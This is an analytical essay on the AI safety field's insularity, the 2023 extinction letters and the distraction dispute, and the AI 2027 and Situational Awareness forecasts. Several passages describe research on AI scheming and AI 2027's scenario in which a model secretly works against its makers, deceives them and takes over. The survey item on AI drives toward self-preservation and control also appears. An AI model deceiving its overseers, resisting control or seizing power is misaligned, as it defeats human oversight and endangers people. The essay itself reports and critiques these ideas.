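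Transformer gives two examples of research that may have suffered. The first is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. Language researchers in universities complain that newcomers to this work ignore their conferences and reinvent their methods. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and blamed the enthusiasm of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. The second is research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A group of critics compared it to research in the 1970s on whether apes could learn language, where hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. The critics pointed out that most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected very powerful AI soon. They took the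 risk seriously but wanted stricter experiments.

The complaint about reinvented methods is the better evidence of an echo chamber, because it means useful knowledge existed nearby and didn't reach the people who needed it. Hendrycks's criticism is evidence against one, since he runs a prominent AI safety organisation. Google DeepMind also announced, in the week the article appeared, that it was pulling back from some of its interpretability work, so at least one large employer could change direction on a popular idea.

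Pressure inside the companies may discourage warnings. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that many policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. Both accounts are anonymous and concern one company. If they are accurate, an outsider who read only OpenAI's published research would underestimate how worried its researchers were. This is the opposite of the usual complaint about echo chambers, which is that they exaggerate the danger.

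Funders similarly influence what people outside the companies say. In a reader reply that Transformer later published, a lawyer argued that researchers often explain the value of their work in terms meant to appeal to a particular funder, such as how many people will move into AI safety full-time. The lawyer worried that researchers lose the ability to judge whether their work does any good when they keep hearing that it matters while everyone outside the field ignores it.

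Some of this isolation is fading. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years. Universities could therefore supply more of the missing criticism, though many academics still can't study the most advanced models from the inside.

### How the field treats its critics

Defenders can point out that AI safety researchers often disagree in public. Yudkowsky's dispute with Open Philanthropy took place on a public forum. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collected interviews with 17 experts, who had to give their own view of the problem without deferring to others. Asked about the field's mistakes, they mentioned insularity, too much reliance on theoretical argument, and extreme opinions that put people off. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the AI safety community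 had quite possibly been harmful for the world. These are serious criticisms, but most of the people who made them had chosen to work on AI risk, and people can argue about how to respond to a danger without examining their belief that it is real.

Insiders who question the foundations of effective altruism can suffer for it. In 2021 two researchers argued in a paper that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous method. They wrote on the movement's forum that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements about the paper, including whether to publish it at all and whether funders would punish them. MacAskill replied that he was sorry, and offered to pay for "red team" work, meaning deliberate attempts to find faults in the movement's ideas and their practical consequences. His offer and the later essay contests show that the movement's leaders wanted criticism, or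 at least wanted to be seen to want it. But people who depend on the same few funders for their next job may still keep quiet.

The collapse of FTX prompted another group of effective altruists to argue that their movement had failed to notice the danger posed by one of its largest donors because it was too homogeneous, hierarchical and insular. FTX is weaker evidence of insularity than it looks, because professional investors with plenty of outside contacts also lost money on it.

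Other people have reached similar worries independently. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, 40 years before MIRI existed, that the catastrophe of machines' dominance would come nearer as they became more capable. In Severin Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most of them barely knew the technical term for the idea. Some may have picked it up from films or the news, and the survey statement itself suggested it to them. Still, people evidently don't need years of reading LessWrong to share the concern. This evidence doesn't extend to precise probabilities and dates, which Wiener didn't offer and which are the beliefs a close group could most easily talk itself into.

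Outside criticism is also easy to find. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the unstated assumptions in the literature on existential risk from AI. They argue that researchers should pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people and institutions use AI, because any catastrophe would have to develop from that use. An AI safety researcher could reply that a system able to act on its own might escape those institutions' control. This debate would be useful because the answer affects whether the next grant should go to studying models or the organisations that deploy them.

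A LessWrong post linking to the paper by Ahmed and her co-authors drew three comments, all about the writing, the formatting or who had posted it. The 2021 critique by two insiders drew more than 300 on the effective altruism forum. Some difference was likely, because many readers knew the two critics, who had described a painful personal experience. But the outsiders' paper made a detailed claim about how LessWrong users come to believe what they do, and nobody in the LessWrong discussion tried to rebut it.

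## The 2023 open letters and the dispute over distraction

In the spring of 2023, warnings about dangerous AI reached a far larger audience than they had in any earlier forum. OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time, on 14 March. Over the next eleven weeks, thousands of people called for a pause in AI development, one of the field's most famous scientists left Google to speak about the risks, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about human extinction. Critics replied that these warnings distracted from harm AI was already doing. Their objection is partly a causal claim, so researchers can test some of it.

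### Three warnings in ten weeks

The first warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which was also behind the 2015 letter. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control, and that unelected executives should not make such decisions for everyone. They mentioned propaganda, job losses and the possibility that nonhuman minds might replace people. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the pause would not cover all AI research, or products already on the market.

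Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the head of the image-generator company Stability AI. The total later reached 31,810. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and wrote in Time magazine that governments should shut down development of such systems altogether. None of the leading companies announced a pause, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

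Geoffrey Hinton had not signed either. His research on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, had won him a share of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and he had worked part-time at Google for a decade. In a New York Times interview published on 1 May, he said he had resigned to speak freely and that part of him regretted his life's work. He also said he could not see how anyone would stop bad people from using AI to do harm. According to the Daily Times' *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, he said he had not left to criticise Google.

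On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In one sentence, the signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't estimate the probability of extinction, explain how it might happen or propose a policy. The Center said it wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them.

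The statement's signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, AI professors in China, climate scientists, Bill Gates and a US congressman. Several senior researchers who had signed the 2015 letter, which did not mention extinction, now signed a statement solely about it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Its headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", although the signatories had not compared the size of the two dangers.

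### What governments did next

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), and a government taskforce on AI models already had £100 million. When the statement appeared, Sunak shared it on Twitter. He told broadcasters that he wanted to reassure anyone it had worried, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

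In October, Sunak quoted the sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) and argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers gave such warnings. He then announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would test new models, and described plans for an international summit at Bletchley Park the following week. No other official cited the warnings so clearly as a reason for a decision, but it is less clear how much they changed, because the institute grew out of the existing taskforce and Sunak had heard from the three executives in private. He also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over extinction yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

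American officials gave the letters much less credit. When a reporter asked about the pause letter on 30 March, the White House press secretary replied that the administration's existing blueprint for AI already addressed a number of the challenges the letter raised, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, but that was only three days after Hinton's interview, and such meetings usually take longer to arrange. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter asked John Kirby of the National Security Council whether the council took the extinction statement seriously, and he replied that the administration had taken AI seriously "since coming into office". Officials prefer to say that they acted unprompted, so these replies don't rule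 out an effect.

The main American step was an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and also covered privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and workers' rights. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, described months of briefings and what had alarmed Biden personally, including fake pictures of his dog and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The order included a way to mark AI-generated content, which the pause letter's signatories had asked for, but the reporters attributed this to Biden's worry about fakes. His deputy chief of staff said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given Biden "plenty more to worry about". None of the officials they quoted mentioned either letter. President Trump revoked the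 order in January 2025.

### The case that extinction is a distraction

The objection about distraction predates the letters. Andrew Ng made it in 2015, when he was concerned about distraction from job losses. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and Tegmark, but thought that a danger that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

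The critics argued that newspapers and legislatures can take up only so many subjects at a time. Journalists, officials and donors also watch one another for clues about what matters, so a striking subject can push out others that are just as serious. Meanwhile, AI was already causing documented harm. Facial recognition works less well for some racial groups than for others, and police have arrested the wrong people after relying on it. If legislators spend an afternoon on how a future system might escape control, they have less time for the systems that police use now. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned that money and legislative attention would shift away from present harms.

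Talk of extinction may also help the companies that make AI. It suggests that their products are very powerful, which could attract customers and investors. On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the statement was a marketing ploy. Rules about future systems cost companies less now than rules about current products. A government that fears future systems will probably ask the few companies able to build them for advice.

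The pause letter gives some support to the complaint about hype. Its signatories claimed that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and cited two papers as evidence, one from OpenAI and one from Microsoft, its main investor. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender used the two companies' work on GPT-4, including the Microsoft paper, as examples of unreliable corporate research. But the first item in the letter's list of research on AI's risks is a paper about the dangers of language models by four researchers who later criticised the letter, including Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

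The companies' interests also differ. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the distraction argument, warning that speculative predictions could draw attention away from present problems. A company that wants to release powerful models without new safety rules benefits if legislators regard the risk of extinction as science fiction. The marketing explanation also doesn't fit Hinton well, since he had just left Google.

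Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the objection out formally:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns both public discussion and proposed laws towards the future.
2. If it does these things, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

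They accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and would also explain the increased fear of extinction. More investment could fund work on present harms too. On the influence of executives, they point out that academics, philanthropists and people from civil society also signed the extinction statement.

Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the dispute, but the reply about investment is still convincing. The reply about executives is weaker, because a varied list of signatories doesn't show whom ministers listened to. Sunak met three chief executives before the statement came out, and in October he said the developers' warnings obliged leaders to act.

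Proof that attention had moved would not settle the dispute, because people who call something a distraction also assume that it deserves less attention than whatever it displaced. If AI has a real chance of causing extinction, legislators should probably spend some time on it, even at the expense of other problems. Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of the risk.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

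*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the objection on the public. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

Each study had four groups. Three read five news headlines, each with a short introduction to the story. One group read about threats to human existence, another about immediate harms, and another about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines each group read would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

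In the first study, respondents then rated how capable AI was of causing each type of harm. In the second, they rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study included all three ratings.

The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually look for a figure below 0.05.

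| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
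| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm, and in the first study they raised those too.

The fall of 0.42 points in the second study is what critics might expect, since bias and job losses could look smaller next to the end of the world. But the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction, and the larger third study did not replicate it. Hoes and Gilardi call the findings on impact mixed and conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim than their title makes.

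Respondents thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes them as "much more worried" about present risks, which overstates the result because people can worry more about a house fire than a burst pipe even if they think the fire is much less likely. Respondents also gave existential and immediate harms similar scores for impact, which is odd if one of the harms is extinction. People who had already given job losses an eight may have had little room left on the scale.

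Separate ratings are also an imperfect test of distraction because a respondent can give every harm a ten, whereas an editor has to choose which story to lead with. Rankings force respondents to choose too, and the first two studies included some, but Hoes and Gilardi based their main test on the ratings. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction, so five more headlines may have had little effect.

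Editors, grantmakers and legislators also have to work within budgets and timetables, which the respondents in the experiments did not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions about institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

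Newspapers covered the warnings heavily, and Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines that linked alarmist coverage of AI to existential themes. But critics got coverage too. In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, the Washington Post ran a dismissive article about elite universities and the "AI apocalypse". Critics such as Bender also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. This suggests that critics gained an audience from the letters, but it doesn't show which stories editors left out. To find out, researchers would have to count articles on subjects such as bias and surveillance before and after the letters, and allow for the overall growth in AI coverage.

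Google searches are a rough measure of public interest. An analyst who works in AI governance compared searches for 14 critics, organisations and topics connected with present harms. Interest in 11 of them was higher after the warnings than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. The analyst then used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, the effect could easily have been zero. For the other four, more interest in existential risk went with more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, fewer for copyright and very slightly fewer for AI ethics. The model assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so the results are weak evidence either way.

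Grant records are more concrete evidence. The Ford and MacArthur foundations awarded three groups that work on present harms $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023. The 2023 total includes $1.33 million that Ford gave to Buolamwini's group that August. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work, without saying over how many years. Three groups can't represent a whole sector, and foundations may have begun to consider the 2023 grants before the letters came out. Still, these groups did not lose their funding in the first few months after the letters, when critics were most worried.

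Grants for AI safety grew after the letters, but they diverted money from work on problems such as bias only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work. Coefficient Giving had chosen AI safety as a cause seven years before the letters, though the letters may have affected how much it gave.

Experts' concerns have not converged on extinction either. In a 2026 survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts each chose the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation. The short period favours harms that are already happening, and one survey can't show whether the experts' priorities had changed since 2023.

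Policymakers continued to work on present harms. Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In the second half of 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, elections, privacy and workers' rights. But bills are easy to introduce, and Boak and O'Brien reported that labour and civil rights groups had put significant pressure on the White House to cover real-world harms. The order might have done more about those harms if they had not been competing with extinction for attention.

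Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, once accepted the distraction argument but changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published their results, and has said publicly that he was wrong. In his view, the executive order was the first of many cases in which campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. Some people who worry about extinction now make the reverse complaint, based on anecdotal evidence, that the association with AI ethics has made politicians in Washington suspicious of the word "safety".

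The critics' best evidence comes from Britain's Bletchley Park summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extreme dangers and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* had already complained that the government was too focused on speculative catastrophes. The organisers replied that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with harms such as bias. This is a reasonable way to plan a two-day summit, provided somebody deals with those harms elsewhere.

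Sunak had promised that the AI Safety Institute would examine every kind of risk, including bias. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. Ministers cited national security and crime, not extinction, as reasons for the change. The warnings of 2023 may have contributed by helping to create an institute that concentrated on extreme risks, but a government worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons could have made the same choice without those warnings.

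## Situational Awareness and AI 2027, two forecasts written for a wide audience

Two widely read forecasts described AGI arriving as early as 2027, whereas the 2023 letters had not said when AI might become dangerous. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argues that the US government will end up in charge of building AGI. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells the story of a company that automates its own AI research and may lose control of the AI it produces. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both left OpenAI in the spring of 2024.

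### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that the company considered this a leak.

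In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows about threefold a year, and that better algorithms provide another threefold gain. Together they multiply effective computation by about ten each year, or 10,000 over four years. He expects further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. He compares the four-year advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. He expects another jump of that size by 2027, which he says makes AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

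Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then work on AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Aschenbrenner thinks the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but that the companies building it cannot keep their secrets from Chinese spies and nobody knows how to control such a system reliably. He therefore predicts in *IV. The Project* that the US government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through defence contracts. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and to March 2020, when officials who had dismissed Covid shut down the country within weeks.

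The growth in computing power is the firmest part of this argument, because people can count chips. It is harder to say how much computation separates a high-school student from an AI researcher, and the predicted date depends on that. Trent Kannegieter (2024) similarly argued in Lawfare that the claim that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim about the government is a prediction, not a recommendation. But he also calls the government project "the only sane one" of the available options, so readers could reasonably take it as advice. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions the historical comparison, arguing that a secret project helps only if it protects some step that a rival can't reproduce. The software that helps a model plan and use tools is a poor candidate, since a few engineers at the author's own start-up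 built a good version in a few months.

### A story told month by month

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario in which he got many things wrong but anticipated American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. He worked on *AI 2027* (2025) with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record. Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

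AI 2027 tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain. By early 2026 its AI systems help it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. Progress then accelerates through the kind of self-improvement that Bostrom described. China steals one of the models in early 2027 and is soon only a few months behind. Later that year, researchers find signs that the newest model is secretly working against them, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they switch to a safer design and humans stay in control, though power may end up with very few people.

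*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team also published separate forecasts of computing power, timelines and the goals that AI systems might develop. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the story's dates were based on the computing power forecast but mostly not on the timelines forecast. The team finished the timelines forecast late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. When the project began, Kokotajlo's own median estimate for AGI was 2027.

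### Effects on politicians, investors and safety groups

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, by the authors' count, and a video retelling reached millions more. Vice President JD Vance appears to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. He did not name the guest or the paper, but Douthat had just interviewed Kokotajlo. Vance's own account is better evidence of readership than exists for most politicians. He did not say that the paper had changed his mind or any decision.

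The evidence that Aschenbrenner influenced the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, is weaker. In November 2024 the commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) mentions this recommendation just before describing Aschenbrenner's essays as influential. The link is inferred from timing, since the essays came out five months earlier and used the same comparison. But *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing such a project for years, so the commissioners could have found the idea elsewhere.

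Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called him the founder of an AGI investment firm less than three weeks after the essays appeared. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. His first backers, who included Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe, had committed money by the time he published, so the published essays did not persuade them, though he may have made the same arguments to them in private. The essays may well have attracted later investors, but this too is an inference from timing. The fund buys investments and does not pay for safety research.

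Several AI safety organisations now plan for AGI within a few years. *AI 2027* can't have caused 80,000 Hours to adopt its new focus, which was announced in March 2025, a month before the scenario came out. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had appeared nine months before the announcement and could have contributed, but so could the AI models released in between. Interest in protecting AI companies from spies also predates both texts. The research organisation RAND published a scale of security levels for AI companies days before *Situational Awareness* appeared, and *AI 2027* uses that scale in its story. The idea of automating safety research is older too. OpenAI set up Aschenbrenner's former team in 2023 partly to build an AI system that could do alignment research. The two forecasts probably helped spread priorities that other people had already set.

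Some smaller effects are easier to document. BlueDot Impact recorded *The Project* for its series of course readings, so people training for the field now encounter Aschenbrenner's case for a government takeover. Alexander has announced a grant to a European team that writes similar scenarios and explains them to EU policymakers, according to *AI Futures Project*, a page on an unofficial wiki about his blog. Lifland believes people who enter AI safety through *AI 2027* understand the danger more clearly than they otherwise would, but he gave no figures. He was disappointed that so few people had written good alternative scenarios, for which *AI 2027* had offered prizes.

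In a comment on the blog of AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, one reader doubted that the authors' work affected anyone with power. Another replied that the authors had spoken to members of Congress. The first reader said that a public statement from a politician or an AI company would be more convincing. Neither named a law or a company decision that the scenario had changed.

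### A curve that bends upwards

The most detailed criticism concerns the model published to explain AI 2027's timelines. One version uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length is called the system's time horizon, and the time horizon of leading systems has doubled repeatedly since 2019. This version of the model estimates the time horizon AI would need to take over programming from people, and when AI would reach it.

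The answer depends heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.5 months and AI needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of work. Reaching that horizon takes 11 doublings from one hour, or 17 from about one minute.

| Time each doubling takes | Starting from one hour | Starting from one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4.5 months | 50 months | 77 months |
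| 1% less than the one before | 47 months | 71 months |
| 10% less than the one before | 31 months | 37 months |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). The horizon then becomes infinite on a fixed date, and AI's capability at the start hardly matters. In the table, starting with a system that can manage only one-minute tasks adds about 27 months if doublings take a constant time, but less than seven months if each is 10% shorter than the last.

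Titotal, a pseudonymous critic, examined the code behind AI 2027 in 2025 and made this one of his main objections. He also argued that the past data gave little support for such a curve, and that many other curves fitted the same few points. He suspected that a gripping story and apparently rigorous research had together led people to take the forecast more seriously than the model deserved.

Lifland told AXRP that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. He also thinks a system that can do tasks that take a person 100 years would need few new skills to do 500-year tasks, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many. These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend eventually, but they don't show when. Lifland decided how sharply it bends mainly from his intuitions about which steps are harder, with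 some weight on past data, and he said the difficulty of choosing the bend's shape was one of the method's biggest limitations.

Lifland and his co-authors accepted some of titotal's specific points and corrected the model, as they had after earlier comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland still rejected the view that forecasts of this kind have little value. In December 2025 they published a new model based on inputs such as computing power and research labour, because companies cannot keep expanding these at the present rate if AGI takes much longer. Lifland originally gave the bending curve, the assumption critics disliked most, a weight of 45%. He now gives it about 90%, but with a wide range of possible strengths, and his forecast has still become later.

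### Later forecasts and the 65% grade

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) documents the authors' changes of mind unusually well, listing the year by which each man thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
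| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland attributes his change in July 2025 to the corrections and to a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. His estimate had earlier fallen from 2038 to 2031 while he was working on the scenario. He attributes that fall partly to the model, partly to faster progress than he expected, and at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Those people may have had good arguments, but beliefs can also spread this way in an echo chamber.

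The forecast dates had been moving later, but in mid-2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the authors' timelines had become slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in their modelling.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the events of 2025 with the story and puts progress on the measures that could be quantified at about 65% of the predicted pace. On average, a year of real progress covered what the story covers in just under eight months. The figure is not the share of predictions that came true. In July 2026 the authors revised it to about 75%, or nine months of the story per year.

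If progress held steady at 65% of the pace in AI 2027, superintelligence would arrive in May 2029, 49 months after publication, rather than in December 2027, 32 months after. At 75%, it would arrive in November 2028. But the pace may not stay steady, because progress in the second half of the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. If that feedback is weaker than AI 2027 assumes, superintelligence could come much later than these dates, even if 2025 went roughly as forecast.

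AI 2027's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research did particularly badly. In a reply to readers, the forecasters explained that they had published before METR's experiment and had set the starting level too high. By late 2025, AI was helping researchers about as much as AI 2027 had assumed it was at the start of the year. The grade therefore correctly reflects the overestimate of what AI could already do, but not the real progress during 2025.

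Even accurate predictions of test scores would not establish when AI will match human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about that date, because they disagree about what the tests measure.

### Whether the forecasts were hype

If the true pace of progress was 65–75% of the pace in AI 2027, the authors overestimated it by between a third and a half. That is a real error, but a modest one for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction, and a wrong date alone doesn't make a forecast hype. The grade doesn't cover the later chapters, in which AI deceives its makers and takes over. The authors warned that their predictions beyond 2026 were much less well grounded.

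In *VET*, a framework for comparing claims about AI, Morris (2026) uses "hype" only for optimistic stories and calls pessimistic ones "doom". She notes that both portray AI as very powerful and improving fast, and worries that doom stories can lead people to trust present systems too much. She also criticizes commentators who treat AI as an ordinary technology, since they may leave people unprepared for rapid change. Her concern about trust doesn't fit *AI 2027* well, because its first chapter describes the AI agents of 2025 as expensive and unreliable, often bungling simple tasks.

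The authors' financial interests matter too. Aschenbrenner predicts that trillions of dollars will go into chips, data centres and power stations, and his fund can profit if other investors come to agree. He also loses money if he is wrong, which suggests that he believes his prediction. Jonas Vollmer, whom Alexander lists as a member of the *AI 2027* project, works at the funder Macroscopic, an early investor in Anthropic. A story in which an AI company nearly destroys the world is an unlikely way to promote that investment, although it does present AI companies as enormously powerful.

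### A dated story and its probability

Vivid detail can make a story feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true. A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of happening in full. Lifland estimated a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% that an AI would develop the goals it has in *AI 2027*, and a less than even chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

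The title also created a problem. The authors chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode). Their median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, was later because they thought AGI might take decades. For example, someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, every other year a smaller one, and the years after 2035 a combined 30%. That person can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is an 85% chance that AGI won't arrive in it.

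Many readers missed this distinction. When the authors published their new model, several newspapers compared its median with the old mode, which made the change look larger than it was. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project said that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror also implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.

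The authors had expressed uncertainty from the start. Alexander subtitled his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But they did not display the medians prominently, and did not add a note about them to the front page until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Lifland concedes that the name contributed to the fixation on dates, though he thinks many people were right to conclude that AGI could come quickly.

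His best defence is that governments should prepare for serious dangers that probably won't happen on a given date. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%. An official who read the scenario and began to prepare would have acted sensibly, even if she misunderstood the odds. But if 2028 begins without AGI, people who took the title as a prediction may pay less attention to the next warning. A title without a year would have avoided much of that risk, though it might have attracted fewer readers.

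### Whether talk of a race speeds it up

A forecast of a race between America and China to build superintelligence could help start one. If American officials believe that China is racing, they have a reason to hurry, and Chinese officials who see them hurrying have a reason to do the same. Aschenbrenner writes that if America is lucky, it will be in an all-out race with China rather than a war. He argues that a clear lead would let America slow down to make its systems safe, but this might not reassure Chinese officials, since he also says that the lead could decide a war.

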